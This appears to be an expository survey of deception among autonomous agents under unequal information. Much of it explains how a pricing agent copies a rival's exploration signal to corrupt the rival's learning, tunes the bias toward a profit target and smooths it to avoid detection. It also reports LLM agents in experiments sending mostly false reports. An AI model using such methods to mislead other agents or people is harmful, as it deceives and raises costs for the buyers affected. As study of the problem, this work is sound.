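# Deception through unequal information in multi-agent autonomous systems

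## What deception and unequal information mean among autonomous agents

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include trading algorithms, self-driving vehicles, warehouse robots and language models that negotiate for customers. When several agents share a market, a road or a network, they form a multi-agent system, and what each one gets depends on what the others do. Often one agent knows something that affects the outcome and another does not. Economists call this information asymmetry, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) traces it to private information that takes resources to observe. An agent with this advantage can become a deceiver by using it to mislead another agent, the victim, into choices that serve the deceiver.

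Suppose a vehicle makes the same trip every morning and can take either of two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when jammed. Route B always takes 20. If the chance of a jam is p, route A takes 10 + 20p minutes on average, which is less than B when p is below 50%. The vehicle normally estimates p at 20%, expects A to take 14 minutes, and chooses it. A second vehicle also uses A and loses five minutes whenever it has to drive behind the first, so it sends false reports of a jam. These raise the first vehicle's estimate of p to 60% and its expected time on A to 22 minutes, so it takes B. The second vehicle avoids the five-minute delay. If A is clear, the first vehicle's trip takes ten minutes longer than it would have on A, although it expected to save two minutes by switching.

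### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Game theory studies such situations mathematically. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent; for the vehicles, a shorter travel time means a higher payoff. A best response is the action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. When A is clear and both vehicles know it, A is the best response for both, because even the second vehicle to take A needs only 15 minutes, compared with 20 on B.

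A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Here, both vehicles take route A in equilibrium, one in 10 minutes and the other in 15. The second vehicle would be better off if the first went elsewhere, but it can't cause that through its own choice of route, so it has to change what the first vehicle believes.

An agent can sometimes get more than its Nash payoff without deception, by committing to a strategy. For example, suppose two delivery robots use the same depot. The leader arrives early or late, and the follower unloads at the north door or the south door. The follower prefers the north door when the leader is early and the south door when it is late. The leader prefers to be early, but cares more about having the follower at the south door.

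| | Follower at north door | Follower at south door |
|---|---|---|
| Leader early | leader 2, follower 1 | leader 4, follower 0 |
| Leader late | leader 1, follower 0 | leader 3, follower 1 |

The leader does better by arriving early whichever door the follower picks, so in the Nash equilibrium it arrives early, the follower goes north, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead openly commits to arriving late on slightly more than half of all days, the follower's best response is to go south every day, and the leader averages almost 3.5. That figure is the Stackelberg value, the most an agent can secure by committing to a strategy first when the other agent then best-responds. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) note in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this value is never lower than what the same agent gets in a Nash equilibrium, and is often higher.

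### A false belief, caused on purpose

Under the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes is false. Dictionaries define it more loosely, as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), finds the dictionary definition too broad because it would also count a white object that looks red in a certain light, or a person who passes on an honest mistake, as a deceiver.

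Deception does not require a lie, or even a statement. A householder who packs a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty deceives the thief if the thief believes it. True statements can deceive too. But the attempt must succeed, either by giving the victim a new false belief or by preserving one the victim would otherwise have dropped. Some philosophers add that the belief must come through evidence, so a book written to convince a man that vampires exist deceives him if he believes it, but an electric shock that causes the same belief does not. By that standard, an agent that gives another a false belief by arranging what it observes has deceived it, but one that does so by overwriting the other's memory has not.

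*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines belief and intention by behaviour, so the terms can be applied to software without settling whether it has a mind. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends to cause an effect if that effect was the reason for its choice, meaning that it would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place. One agent deceives another about a proposition when it intends to cause the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

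One worked example is a war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets a payoff of 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

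In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only when it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, whereas retreating would draw an attack and leave it with 1. When the opponent sees a defence it holds off, which is the right choice nine times in ten. The other time the signaller is weak, and the opponent would have attacked had it known. It acts as though the signaller were strong, so by the behavioural test it holds a false belief. The signaller intended this, since a weak signaller would retreat if the opponent were never going to attack. The remaining condition holds almost on a technicality, because the signaller defends whatever its strength and so its behaviour shows no belief that it is strong.

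The definition excludes honest mistakes. A submarine that truthfully reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel may mislead its partner, and a tennis umpire may misjudge a ball and call it in, but neither deceives anyone. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that shift the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. Beliefs must still be inferred under this definition, but intentions need not be. The two definitions will usually give the same result when an engineer has tuned an agent to deceive.

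### Silence and predictability

Philosophers disagree about whether hiding a page of the newspaper so that someone never hears of a distant earthquake is deception. Some say it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reply that it only keeps the reader ignorant, which is different from causing a false belief, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing it is Riga. AI researchers often use the wider sense of deception, which includes hiding information. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing the game *Among Us*, uses it, as does *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022).

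In one game from that 2022 paper, an AI system decides whether a human commander sees an intelligence report on whether a nuclear strike is coming. The AI wants to prevent any launch, but the commander wants to launch if a strike is coming and only then. When a strike is more likely than not, the commander would launch without the report, so the AI reveals it. When a strike is less likely, the AI withholds the report, which it can do without having read it.

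The narrower sense is more useful for predicting what a victim will do, because an agent can allow for its own ignorance but not for a belief it doesn't know is false. The effect of silence depends on what the victim expects. If a traffic service never reports anything, the first vehicle keeps its 20% estimate. If the service normally reports every jam but withholds a report of one on A, the vehicle becomes convinced that A is clear.

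Exploiting a predictable opponent, by contrast, does not require a false belief. The depot leader announced its plan and kept to it. A leader need not announce its plan if the follower learns from experience with a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) explains that such a learner ends up best-responding to a player that repeats one action. Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret learner can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value. The player can do this without misleading the learner about what it faces.

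When an opponent gets more than the Stackelberg value, it is harder to say whether it is deceiving the learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learning algorithm manipulable if some opponent in some game can beat that value by a margin that does not vanish over time. Deng and colleagues found such games for learners that have at least three actions and favour whichever has done best so far. The opponent in these games makes past results a poor guide to future ones, which comes close to planting a false belief.

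### What the deceiver may know

An agent can deceive only if it has information that the others are unaware of, according to *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (2025). That information may concern how the victim learns. An agent that does not know how its payoff depends on its actions has to experiment. It adds a small variation, called an exploration signal, to its action, observes the payoff, and moves in whichever direction helped. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) consider a rival that observes a signal correlated with the victim's variation, possibly noisy and intermittent, and adds a multiple of it to its own action. The rival's action then tends to change whenever the victim's does, and the victim attributes the combined effect to its own change. The victim still measures its payoff accurately,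 but its estimate of which way to move is off by an amount proportional to the correlation, and smaller experiments do not remove the error. This can happen between two firms setting prices. Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda (2026), in *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play*, extend the idea to agents such as wheeled robots, which can move only in certain directions at any moment.

In the war game, the advantage is instead the signaller's knowledge of its own type. A type is a private characteristic of an agent, such as its goal or capability, that other agents have only beliefs about. A delivery robot that conceals its destination has the same kind of advantage.

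A deceiver may also know the true structure of the game while the victim misunderstands it. If the first vehicle does not realise that the sender of the traffic reports wants the same road, it has no reason to doubt the reports. Theorists model such misunderstandings as hypergames, in which each player may have a different view of what the game is.

An agent can also deceive another about facts that the victim cannot check. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent received the true values of the cells on a map and sent a target and a reported value to a second agent, which had no other information. The incentives rewarded both joint success and individual advantage. Of 128 reports, 72 were false. The second agent chose cells whose value the first had inflated, and the first took the truly valuable ones in the following round. Ward and colleagues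 proved in their 2022 paper that no agent has an incentive to signal, truthfully or otherwise, something that the other already observes, so letting the victim observe the values directly would remove the motive.

### Where the system comes to rest

A single false report changes one trip, but over many mornings the victim adapts. The long-run outcome is the pattern of actions the agents keep repeating once they have stopped adjusting. Suppose A is jammed on six mornings out of 30, and the second vehicle always knows when it is and reports every real jam. If the second vehicle never lied, the first would take A on the clear mornings and B on the others, and its trips would average 12 minutes.

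If the deceiver adds four false alarms, ten reports arrive in 30 mornings and six of them are true, which gives exactly the 60% belief that sends the first vehicle to B. Even a victim that knows the deceiver's habits should keep believing the reports, because it averages 13.3 minutes by following them and 14 by ignoring them. Each lie saves the deceiver five minutes, so it always has a reason to tell more, but beyond six false alarms the victim does better to ignore it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game whose setup limits deception, because the signaller can benefit from a false signal in only one round out of ten. The victim's best policy in that game is to keep trusting the signaller.

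A deceiver that cannot limit how often it lies reports a jam every morning. The reports then carry no information, so the victim ignores them, including the true ones. Its estimate of the chance of a jam returns to 20%, and it takes A every day, which puts the deceiver behind the victim's car again.

Suppose the victim trusts only its own measurements and tries A on a few mornings picked at random. If the deceiver can find out which mornings, it can send extra traffic onto A until 60% of the trials run into a jam. Every measurement is accurate, but the victim still learns a wrong model, in which A averages 22 minutes. It settles on B for good, and new trials only reinforce the error.

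Average minutes per trip come out as follows if the deceiver takes B whenever A is jammed, leaving the trial mornings aside.

| What the victim does | Victim | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Receives honest reports | 12 | 16 |
| Keeps believing, with four false alarms in 30 mornings | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Stops listening | 14 | 16 |
| Learns a wrong model | 20 | 12 |

The wrong model is by far the worst result for the victim and the best for the deceiver. In *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024) use the term "deceptive Nash equilibrium" for the stable point that learning agents reach when a deceiver distorts what the victim learns about its own payoff. The victim has found its best response, but in a different game from the one it is in. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang and colleagues prove that play converges to the neighbourhood of such a point at a rate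 of the same order as honest learning, provided the deceiver does not tie its actions too strongly to the victim's experiments. The victim therefore sees no instability that might give the deception away. Whether the shift in equilibrium favours the deceiver depends on how the two agents' payoffs fit together.

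## Two firms setting prices, one of which knows how the other experiments

Two firms sell competing products, and each sets its own price. Buyers prefer firm 1's product, so firm 2 has to charge less to sell anything. This duopoly is the running example in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, which Tang and colleagues published in a control-engineering journal in December 2025. Firm 2 deceives firm 1 only by moving its own price in time with firm 1's experiments, without sending false messages or touching firm 1's data.

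Buyers purchase 100 units in total, whatever the prices. If firm 1 charges x₁ and firm 2 charges x₂, firm 2 sells (x₁ − x₂)/p units and firm 1 sells the rest, where p measures how strongly buyers prefer firm 1. Firm 2 sells nothing if the prices are equal, and with p = 0.2 it gains five sales for each unit of price by which it undercuts firm 1. Each unit costs either firm 30 to make, so a firm's profit per unit sold is its price minus 30.

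Firm 1's best response is to charge 25 plus half of firm 2's price. Firm 2's is to charge 15 plus half of firm 1's. Each rule is a reaction curve, a line showing a firm's best response to every price the other could set, and the lines cross at the Nash equilibrium. There firm 1 charges 43.33 and earns 888.9, and firm 2 charges 36.67 and earns 222.2. (One figure caption in the paper gives firm 1's Nash price as 50, which contradicts the paper's own formula.)

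### Finding the best price without a model

Firms that knew these formulas could work out their prices on paper. *Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Noncooperative Games* (Frihauf, Krstic and Basar, 2012) gives a method for firms that don't know them. Each player only has to measure its own payoff, whereas classical methods require it to know how that payoff depends on everyone's actions and what the others are doing. The method builds on extremum seeking, an engineering technique for finding the peak of an unknown curve by varying the input slightly and watching the output.

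In a crude version that can be done by hand, Firm 1 charges one unit more than usual for a while, then one unit less, and compares profits. At the Nash equilibrium, where its usual price is 43.33, charging 44.33 or 42.33 earns it the same profit, 883.9, so it has no reason to change its price. If the higher price had earned more, it would have raised its usual price.

The actual method does this continuously. Firm 1 keeps a base price u₁ and adds a small sinusoid, a smooth regular wave, so that at time t it charges

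x₁ = u₁ + a sin(ω₁t)

where a is the height of the wave and ω₁ its frequency. The wave is firm 1's exploration signal. Firm 2 does the same around its own base price u₂, at a different frequency ω₂.

Let J₁ be firm 1's profit. Let ∇₁J₁ be the rate at which it changes with firm 1's own price, and ∇₂J₁ the rate at which it changes with firm 2's. (Tang and colleagues define J as minus the profit, which reverses the signs but leaves the argument the same.) For small waves, firm 1's profit at any moment is roughly

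J₁(u) + a sin(ω₁t) ∇₁J₁ + a sin(ω₂t) ∇₂J₁

where J₁(u) is the profit at the two base prices. Firm 1 sees only the total, but it wants to know ∇₁J₁, the slope of its profit in its own price. To get it, firm 1 multiplies the total by (2/a) sin(ω₁t) and lets the result average out over many waves.

- The first term averages to zero, because a sinusoid is above zero as much as it is below.
- The second term now contains sin²(ω₁t), which averages one half, so what remains is exactly ∇₁J₁.
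- The third term contains sin(ω₁t) sin(ω₂t). Waves of different frequencies keep drifting in and out of step, so their product averages to zero.

Each firm raises its base price while the estimated slope of its own profit is positive and lowers it while the slope is negative. Apart from the small waves, prices settle at the Nash equilibrium, where both slopes are zero. Frihauf, Krstic and Başar (2010) had already used sinusoids in this way to estimate slopes in *Nash equilibrium seeking for games with non-quadratic payoffs*.

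### How firm 2 gets into firm 1's estimate

The third term drops out only because firm 2's price contains nothing at firm 1's frequency. Suppose firm 2 finds out what ω₁ is. It can then add a copy of firm 1's wave to its own price, with a weight δ:

x₂ = u₂ + a [sin(ω₂t) + δ sin(ω₁t)]

Firm 1's profit now contains an extra term, aδ sin(ω₁t) ∇₂J₁. When firm 1 multiplies by (2/a) sin(ω₁t), this term also produces sin²(ω₁t), so it survives the averaging. Firm 1's estimate of its own slope becomes

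∇₁J₁ + δ∇₂J₁

The second part is the effect of firm 2's price on firm 1's profit. Firm 1 mistakes this for an effect of its own price because the two prices rise and fall in the same rhythm.

In the duopoly, ∇₂J₁ equals 5(x₁ − 30). When firm 2 raises its price by one unit, five buyers switch to firm 1, and each adds firm 1's margin, x₁ − 30, to its profit. The term is positive whenever firm 1 sells above cost, so a positive δ makes higher prices look better to firm 1 than they are.

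Working through the example by hand shows how large the error is. Both firms start at their Nash prices, and firm 1 tries prices one unit higher and one unit lower. Its profits are as follows.

| Firm 1 tries | Firm 2's price stays at 36.67 | Firm 2 moves half as far, in step |
|---|---|---|
| 44.33 | 883.9 | 919.7 |
| 42.33 | 883.9 | 853.1 |

In the last column, where δ is 0.5, firm 1 concludes that each extra unit of price adds about 33 to its profit, so it raises its price. But either change would have reduced its profit by 5 if firm 2 had kept its price fixed.

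Firm 2 still learns its own true best response, because it multiplies its profit by sin(ω₂t) and anything at firm 1's frequency averages out. The exception is when firm 1 has also discovered ω₂ and is deceiving firm 2 in return.

### The false belief and the rotated reaction curve

If firm 1 looked at its sales during the experiments, it would think its customers were more loyal than they are. It would see that raising its price by one unit loses 5(1 − δ) buyers, or 2.5 when δ is 0.5, but the true figure is 5.

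Tang and colleagues describe the belief as one about the level of sales. They show that firm 1 behaves as if its sales were higher than they are by (δ/2p)(x₁ − 30). At a price of 50 and δ = 0.5, that is 25 imaginary sales on top of 50 real ones. Firm 1's accounts never include the imaginary sales, and the profits it records are correct. But it acts as if the imaginary sales were real, which is enough for a false belief under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition.

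Other descriptions also fit, since firm 1's software estimates a slope and has no model of sales. Elsewhere, the paper describes firm 1 as believing that buyers dislike firm 2 more than they actually do. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) gives a similar description for markets with more than two firms, where the victim misjudges how appealing its competitors' products are.

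If firm 2 openly paid firm 1 a subsidy of 2.5δ(x₁ − 30)², a fully informed firm 1 would choose the same prices as the deceived one. The subsidy would be zero at a price of 30 and grow with the square of the margin. At δ = 0.5 it would come to 500, which is firm 2's entire profit at that point, whereas with deception firm 2 gets the higher price without paying firm 1 anything.

The error also makes firm 1's reaction curve steeper, rotating it about the point where firm 1 charges 30 and firm 2 charges 10. Without deception, firm 1's best response rises by half a unit for each unit that firm 2 adds to its price. With deception, it rises by 1/(2 − δ), which is 0.67 at δ = 0.5 and 0.83 at δ = 0.7929. The curve still passes through the same point because firm 1 makes no margin at a price of 30. The number of buyers firm 2 sends it then has no effect on its profit, so there is nothing to misattribute.

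Firm 2's reaction curve stays where it was, so the two lines now cross at higher prices:

x₁ = 30 + 40/(3 − 2δ)

x₂ = 30 + 20/(3 − 2δ)

This crossing is the deceptive Nash equilibrium, where only firm 2 is actually best-responding. At δ = 0.5, firm 1 charges 50 and firm 2 charges 40. Firm 2 can't do better against a price of 50, but firm 1's true best response to 40 is 45, which would earn it 1,125 instead of 1,000.

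Deception rotates the victim's curve in games with quadratic payoffs, like this one, though in some such games it shifts the curve sideways instead. When payoffs are not quadratic, deception can bend the curve into a new shape, and Tang and colleagues point out that this can create more than one resting point.

### Tuning the deception to a profit target

Firm 2 doesn't know the sales formulas either, so it can't calculate the best δ. Instead it picks a profit it would like to earn and adjusts δ slowly:

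rate of change of δ = ε × (target profit − current profit)

where ε is a small positive number. Engineers call this an integrator, because δ accumulates all the past shortfalls. A car's cruise control can hold its speed on a hill in the same way, by opening the throttle further for as long as the car is too slow. Here δ keeps growing while firm 2 earns less than its target, and shrinks when it earns more. It stops only when profit and target match. Apart from its own profit, the only thing firm 2 needs to know is how firm 1 experiments.

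Tang and colleagues simulated the market with a target of 1,000, more than four times firm 2's Nash profit. In that run δ reached 0.4 after 12 seconds and about 0.8 after 100, then settled at 0.7929. Firm 1's price ended near 58.28 and firm 2's near 44.14.

Profits and prices oscillated before settling, which might make a victim suspicious. A modified integrator that also reacts to the size of the current shortfall removed most of the oscillation, and the paper gives making the deception harder to detect as one reason for using it. Firm 2 can also use the same kind of rule to target a particular price of its own instead of a profit.

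The theorem behind the simulation covers games with any number of players. It assumes that honest learning would lead to a single Nash equilibrium, that the deceiver's target is attainable, and that the players start close enough to the deceptive equilibrium. If δ changes slowly enough, the waves are small enough and their frequencies are high enough, prices and δ converge exponentially to a small neighbourhood of that equilibrium. Under these conditions the market still settles, but at different prices than it would without deception.

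### Who gains and who pays

Deception can benefit the deceiver only if each side's payoff depends on what the other does. Firm 2 can bias firm 1's estimate only if firm 2's price affects firm 1's profit, and it gains from moving firm 1's price only if that price affects its own profit. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang and colleagues turn this into a formal condition that also accounts for how the two players respond to each other. When the condition holds, the deceiver can always improve its payoff with some small weight, positive or negative.

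The weight has to be positive in the duopoly. The outcomes for four values of δ are below. The figures for buyers' spending are our own calculations from the price and sales formulas.

| δ | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.33 | 36.67 | 888.9 | 222.2 | 4,111 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| 0.75 | 56.67 | 43.33 | 888.9 | 888.9 | 4,778 |
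| 0.7929 | 58.28 | 44.14 | 828.4 | 1,000 | 4,828 |

For any δ between 0 and 0.75, both firms earn more than at the true Nash equilibrium. This is benevolent deception, meaning deception that leaves the victim better off. Firm 2 produces it by choosing any target between 222.2 and about 888.8. It doesn't need to consider the victim's interests, and it can't tell from its own profit when the victim starts to lose.

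A firm can gain by being wrong about its own market because its rival responds to its price. An honest firm 1 takes firm 2's price as given, so it holds its own price down to avoid losing too many buyers. But when firm 1 charges more, firm 2 soon does too, and some of the buyers firm 1 lost come back.

If firm 1 could publicly commit to a price, it would take this into account. It would choose 50, firm 2 would respond with 40, and firm 1 would earn 1,000, its Stackelberg value. A δ of 0.5 happens to lead firm 1 to the same price. Above 0.5, firm 1's profit falls, and above 0.75 it earns less than it would have without the deception.

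Firm 2 could also commit to a price, but it would gain very little. Its best choice is 40. An undeceived firm 1 responds with 45, and firm 2 earns 250, which is only slightly more than its Nash profit and a quarter of what it makes at δ = 0.7929. Nearly all of its gain therefore comes from firm 1's mistake rather than from firm 2's predictability.

The buyers pay for the firms' entire gain in profit, because they always purchase 100 units and those units always cost 3,000 to make. At δ = 0.7929 they spend 17% more than at the Nash equilibrium. Firm 1's sales also drop from 67 units to 29, and the buyers who switch to firm 2 get the product they like less. The deception is benevolent only if the buyers are ignored, as they are in this model, where the two firms are the only players. For the buyers, the result is much like that of a price-fixing agreement, although firm 1 never agreed to fix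 prices.

Benevolent deception also occurs outside this market. In a three-player game in the same paper, player 1 deceives player 3 and reduces its own cost from 22.5 to its target of 5. The other two players' costs also fall.

### The frequency as a shared key

Tang and colleagues compare firm 1's learning to symmetric-key encryption, in which the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles a message. Firm 1 adds its wave to its price, which gives the experiment's effect on profit a particular rhythm. It then multiplies profit by the same wave to separate that effect from everything else affecting profit. The wave's frequency is the key, and the method works as long as every firm uses a different frequency.

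A rival that doesn't know how firm 1 experiments only adds disturbances to firm 1's profit, and these average out. Firm 2 does know, so it can influence firm 1's profit in a way that firm 1 will mistake for the result of its own experiment.

A fixed frequency is a poor key because firm 1 constantly reveals it in its own price. The frequency never changes, so firm 2 has to learn it only once.

Firm 2's copy of the wave doesn't have to be well timed either. If it has the right frequency but runs ahead of or behind firm 1's wave, the term in firm 1's estimate changes from δ∇₂J₁ to cos(φ) δ∇₂J₁, where φ is the timing error as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full wave. An error of 60 degrees halves the term, and the integrator compensates by doubling δ. Only an error of exactly 90 or 270 degrees removes the term. Between those two angles the term changes sign, so firm 2 would have to adjust δ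 in the opposite direction.

An error in the frequency is more serious, because the copy then drifts steadily in and out of step with the original. Over time its effect averages to zero, as the effect of firm 2's own wave does.

Random experiments are harder to copy, since no single number describes them. In *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs*, the deceiver must measure the victim's random variation as it happens and know how the victim scales it. A deceiver that does both gets the same kind of result. In a two-player example where each player tries to minimise a cost, the deceiver reached its target cost of −2, compared with 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. The victim's cost rose from −1 to about −0.06.

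Deception can work even when the deceiver's measurements are poor. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* simulates two players who divide their demand between two shared resources. The deceiver gets only a noisy measurement of the victim's random experiment, and only in three-quarters of the rounds. Missing a quarter of the rounds weakens the effect by a quarter, but averaged over 300 runs, play still moved to the deceptive equilibrium, where the deceiver's cost was lower.

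The deceiver needs information about the current round. When Tang and colleagues delayed the leaked signal by one round, play returned to near the true equilibrium. The same happened when the victim drew a new experiment after the leak, or privately reversed the direction of its experiment half the time.

### Why firm 1's own records look right

Like the vehicle that tested route A, firm 1 measures accurately but reaches the wrong answer. At the deceptive equilibrium, its estimated slope is zero, as it would expect at its best price. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because averaging over a longer period removes the noise but not the bias.

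Firm 1 could discover its error by suddenly cutting its base price, because firm 2 copies only the wave and takes time to adjust its own base price. At δ = 0.7929, a cut from 58.28 to 47.07 would immediately raise firm 1's profit from 828 to about 1,457, and the profit would stay high until firm 2 began to respond. But the learning rule changes the base price only when the estimated slope is not zero. Here it is zero, so firm 1 would not try such a cut unless it already doubted its method.

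Firm 1 could also look for the copied wave in firm 2's price. In the simulation the waves have a height of 0.05, so the copied one is about 0.04 high, at exactly firm 1's frequency. The method does not use firm 2's price, since it was designed for players that can see only their own payoffs. In many real markets prices are public, and a firm could record its rival's prices and search them for its own frequency. Public prices would be just as useful to firm 2, which could learn the frequency from firm 1's price.

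### How far the result reaches

The evidence is all from proofs and simulations. None of these papers tests the method on real market data, and the duopoly is much simpler than a real market, since sales respond instantly to prices and firm 1's profit depends only on the two prices.

The simulated firms also experiment very fast. Firm 1's frequency of 7,877.75 is about 1,250 full waves a second, so δ took roughly 125,000 waves to get close to its final value. A shop that completed one wave a day would need more than 300 years to complete that many. Fewer waves might well be enough, because the theorem establishes only that some frequency is high enough, not what it is. Still, the threat looks more realistic for software that sets prices or allocates resources many times a second than for shops that change their prices weekly.

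The model also fixes total demand at 100 units. Buyers can switch firms but can't decline to buy, so the two firms together can charge any price without losing sales. If some buyers stopped buying as prices rose, the deceiver's gain and the range of benevolent deception would probably both be smaller.

Firm 2 can earn at most 2,000 in this duopoly, nine times its Nash profit. Tang and colleagues state that it can attain any positive profit, which is true of the equations, but any higher target requires firm 1 to sell a negative number of units. Firm 2 reaches the limit at δ = 1, where it charges 50, firm 1 charges 70, and every buyer goes to firm 2. Firm 1 sells nothing, yet its software does not cut the price because its estimated slope is zero.

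At δ = 1.5, firm 1's reaction curve has rotated so far that it is parallel to firm 2's. The two curves never cross, so there is no equilibrium. Just below that value, an equilibrium still exists at enormous prices, but the closer δ gets to 1.5, the closer the firms must start to that equilibrium to reach it.

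## When several agents deceive, and when the deception fails

Most markets have more than two sellers, and more than one of them may know how the others experiment. Tang and colleagues study oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers, in which any firm can deceive any number of rivals by copying their exploration waves, as firm 2 did in the duopoly.

### A market with more firms

Each product in this model has an appeal, g, and G is the sum of all the appeals. If buyers want S units in total, firm i sells

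sᵢ = (gᵢ/G) × [S + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)]

where x stands for prices and the sum runs over firm i's rivals. When all prices are equal the sum is zero, and the firms share the demand in proportion to their appeal. A firm that raises its price loses buyers to every rival, and loses the most to the most appealing one. (Tang and colleagues write the model with resistances, R = 1/g, because sales then behave like currents in a parallel electrical circuit.)

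If firm k deceives firm i with weight δ, firm i acts as though firm k's appeal were (1 − δ)gₖ instead of gₖ. At δ = 1, firm i sets its price as if no buyer would switch to firm k. The more appealing firm k's product is, the smaller the weight firm k needs to cause a given error. A negative weight has the opposite effect, making firm i overrate firm k's product and cut its own price.

The firms may use waves of different heights, whereas the duopoly model used one height for both. A deceiver therefore has to know the height of the victim's wave as well as its frequency. Getting the height wrong hardly matters with a single victim, because the integrator that tunes δ also corrects for the error. It matters more when a firm deceives several rivals at once, because the firm applies one weight to all the copied waves and can't correct each error separately.

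Tang and colleagues prove that the market keeps a stable equilibrium if the norm of the deceivers' weights is below 1, that is, if the squares of the weights add up to less than 1. The proof uses a standard test, in which each firm's own price must affect its learning more than all its rivals' prices combined. For an honest firm, the effect of its own price is exactly twice as large. Deception reduces that effect by at most the norm times the rivals' combined effect, so the firm's own price still has the larger effect when the norm is below 1. The earlier theorem for general games showed that some range of small weights was safe, but did not give its width.

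The bound of 1 is cautious. In the study's simulation, firm 1 deceives firm 3 and aims for a profit of 1,200, while firm 2 is a bystander. The three firms' products have appeals of 1.49, 2.78 and 1.25, and cost 20, 29 and 30 to make. Tang and colleagues report that prices were still stable at a weight of 2.486, far outside the guaranteed range. However, their calculation of that weight mistakenly gives firm 3 the same price sensitivity as firm 1. With the sensitivity that follows from the stated appeals, the weight is about 1.09, and the market would stay stable up to a weight of about 4.9. Recalculating the rest of the example gives these results.

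| | Nash price | Price with deception | Nash profit | Profit with deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 (deceiver) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 1,071 | 1,200 |
| Firm 2 (bystander) | 59.2 | 61.3 | 1,261 | 1,444 |
| Firm 3 (victim) | 54.9 | 62.0 | 602 | 616 |

Firm 2 gains the most, although it deceives no one. Firm 3 raises its price far more than the others do, and firm 2's product appeals most to the buyers who leave. Even the victim gains slightly. As in the duopoly, these gains come from the buyers, who spend about 5% more for the same 100 units.

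### Two firms that deceive each other

In the duopoly, firm 1 could also discover firm 2's frequency and copy its wave. Tang and colleagues call this mutual deception. In their example, firm 1 aims for a profit of 1,200 and firm 2 for 1,800. The weight firm 1 uses on firm 2 settles at δ₁ = 0.459, the weight firm 2 uses on firm 1 settles at δ₂ = 0.848, and both firms reach their targets.

The table compares this with honest play and with the case where only firm 2 deceives. The prices and the whole middle row are calculated from the model's formulas.

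| Who deceives | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| Only firm 2 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 195 | 1,800 |
| Both | 69.8 | 55.8 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

If firm 2 earns 1,800 either way, firm 1 gains about 1,000 by deceiving it in return. Firm 2 now also underestimates how many buyers it loses when it raises its price, so it charges more and leaves firm 1 more of the market. Neither price is a best response to the other. Buyers spend 6,000 in total, 46% more than at the Nash equilibrium.

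Two firms can't reach every pair of targets. Three conditions must hold.

- The market must have a stable equilibrium at the two weights. In the duopoly, this means that both weights are below 2 and (2 − δ₁)(2 − δ₂) is greater than 1.
- At that equilibrium, each firm's profit must equal its target.
- The weights themselves must settle, even though each firm keeps adjusting its own while the other does the same.

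The first condition makes mutual deception riskier than deception by one firm. A weight of 1 is safe if only one firm deceives, since a lone deceiver can use a weight of up to 1.5. If both firms use a weight of 1, the product is exactly 1 and the market has no equilibrium.

The third condition holds in the example because of how the firms' profits respond to small changes near the equilibrium. Raising δ₂ by 0.01 increases firm 2's profit by about 72 and lowers firm 1's by about 31. Raising δ₁ by 0.01 increases both profits by about 20. If δ₂ drifts too high, firm 1 falls short of its target and raises δ₁. That pushes firm 2 further above its target, so firm 2 lowers δ₂ again. In a game where each player's deception hurt the other player more than it helped the deceiver, the two could instead keep raising their weights in response to each other.

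### Targets that are too high

As a lone deceiver in the duopoly raises its target, the weight it needs approaches the limit of 1.5. The gap is √(500/target), which is 0.71 for a target of 1,000 and 0.1 for a target of 50,000, though the larger target is possible only in theory.

The market also has to start closer to the deceptive equilibrium to reach it. One reason is that the integrator can overshoot before it settles, and a greedy deceiver has little room to overshoot before passing 1.5. Adjusting δ quickly is less of a problem. Tang and colleagues show that, for firms with equal costs, the equilibrium withstands small disturbances however fast firm 2 adjusts.

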